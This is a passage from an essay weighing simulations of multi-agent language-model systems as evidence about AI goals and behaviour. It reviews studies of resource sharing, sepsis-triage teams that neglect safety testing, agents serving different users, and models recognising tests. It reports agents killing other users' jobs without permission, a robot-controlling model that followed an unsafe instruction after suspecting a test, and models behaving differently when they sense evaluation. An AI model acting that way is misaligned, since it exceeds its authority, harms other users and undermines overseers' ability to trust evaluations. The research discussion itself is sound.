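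Other changes weakened cooperation. Overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not talk to each other. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. These models are now far out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

### A team that leaves safety to someone else

Newer simulations look more like real work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

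The instructions set two targets, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would need to treat 27 of them to reach the first target, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between them.

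Teams generally chose less safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the safety target was to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17 points.

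Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the teams' sepsis results to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else, rather than to the teams caring more about saving money. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. They didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12 to 10 points.

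The researchers also tried several fixes. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The most effective fix was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reminding everyone of the rules may likewise not be enough if nobody has the job of applying them to the work as a whole.

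This is a point in favour of simulation. A high score for saving money would have fitted the teams' behaviour, but it would not have given anyone the idea of appointing a safety lead.

### When each agent serves a different person

In the sepsis task, all the agents worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. They compared teams, in which each person had their own agent, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows how teams whose agents could communicate performed in three of the four environments. For the shared budget and code releases, the figures are the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients seen in time without another patient losing their appointment altogether.

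| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code waiting for release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Fully booked clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants placed a shared order or booking, and one user had made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

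An agent that ignores another user's request might seem not to care about that person, but often it hadn't seen the request. In at least 94% of cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the agent ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Claude episodes with a check that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the check. As with the mouse that misreads the smell, changing what the agent knew helped to show how to interpret its behaviour.

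The remaining failures are harder to interpret. When sharing a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents killed or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. An agent might do this to help its own user, or to make better use of the budget, since the group usually achieved more in runs where it happened. We could test this by giving an agent the chance to cancel an unimportant job when its own user would gain nothing.

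### Does a simulation match the real world?

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation's value depends on how closely it matches reality. They refer to *link uncertainty*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it should explain. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two types sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The board ends up segregated, although no coin needs a majority of its own type nearby. The model shows how segregation could arise, but not why it arose in any real city. Researchers did not test that link until years later, when they found limited evidence that such preferences play a part.

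Simulations of AI agents have one advantage over Schelling's coins, which is that the agents can be the same models that people use. Only the tasks, users and surroundings are artificial, but these can greatly affect the results. Mythos Preview had the largest safety gap in the sepsis task and the smallest in the news task, so even one simulation was a poor guide to another. To reduce this uncertainty, researchers would need evidence from real use, such as how often deployed teams of agents skip the final test of a program.

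The way people use agents also changes. Rajcic and Søgaard call this a convincing argument against simulations, since we would have to predict future uses to simulate them. We can't use a record of how agents managed a lake to predict how they will share a computing budget without a hypothesis about what stays the same. It could be a goal, and making such predictions is one of the main reasons for attributing goals, but it could also be something else, such as a tendency to leave problems to others.

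Agents may also realise that they are in a simulation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%, with the newest model from each of the three main companies doing best. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

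It is less clear how often models act on such suspicions. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of runs where it showed signs of suspecting a test, and in 39% of other runs. But in one run, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then followed the unsafe instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies in which awareness of a test changed behaviour, and one in which adding or removing statements of that awareness had at most small effects.

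This problem affects all behavioural evidence, including MEG scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls it the blind spot of any behavioural instrument. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Simulations may have a small advantage. In the robot study, models expressed suspicion in 6% of runs where they controlled the robot step by step, compared with 19% of single exchanges. However, most of these cases came from one model, and a model can recognise a test without saying so.

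### Deciding what to record

Simulations don't remove the need to choose a framework. Suppose we want to record persistence. A mouse that keeps running to the corner where the cheese was yesterday is persistent about the corner but not about the cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* describes a task in which a tower of blocks falls partway through, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding counts as persistence because we know the model's task was to build a tower. The paper also warns that a model may repeat an action only because it is stuck in a loop, so repetition alone doesn't show that it is pursuing a goal.

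Researchers also have to define harm. The sepsis study counted missing a patient as harm, but not going over budget. This is a sensible choice, but the scores for safety and savings moved in opposite directions by design. If the researchers had counted overspending as the harm instead, the teams would probably have looked better than the single agents. The study's reader also had to judge from the logs whether an agent had acted with "corrective intent", which brings back both the intentions and the log-reading that Rajcic and Søgaard wanted to avoid.

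The other simulations also include goals. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes GovSim's agents as balancing individual goals against the collective goal of sustainability. Paliskara and colleagues had to decide how valuable each user's jobs were before they could score a team. To check how much these values mattered, they changed them but kept the jobs in the same order of importance. When they used simple ranks as the values, the winner changed in only one of the 128 comparisons between a team and a coordinator. The exact values therefore hardly mattered, but the researchers still had to choose the order.

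Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that measuring an outcome is different from attributing a goal, since we can record whether the fish survive without claiming that any agent wanted them to. But someone still has to choose which outcome to measure, just as someone has to choose the target for MEG. If depending on such a choice prevents a goal-directedness score from being objective, it also prevents a simulation's results from being objective.

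A goal hypothesis can also suggest what to simulate next. Agents that fish sparingly may want the lake to survive, or only want to catch more fish over the year. Both hypotheses predict restraint for most of the year. If we told the agents this month was the last, those that cared only about their own catch would take as much as they could, while those that wanted the lake to survive would still hold back.
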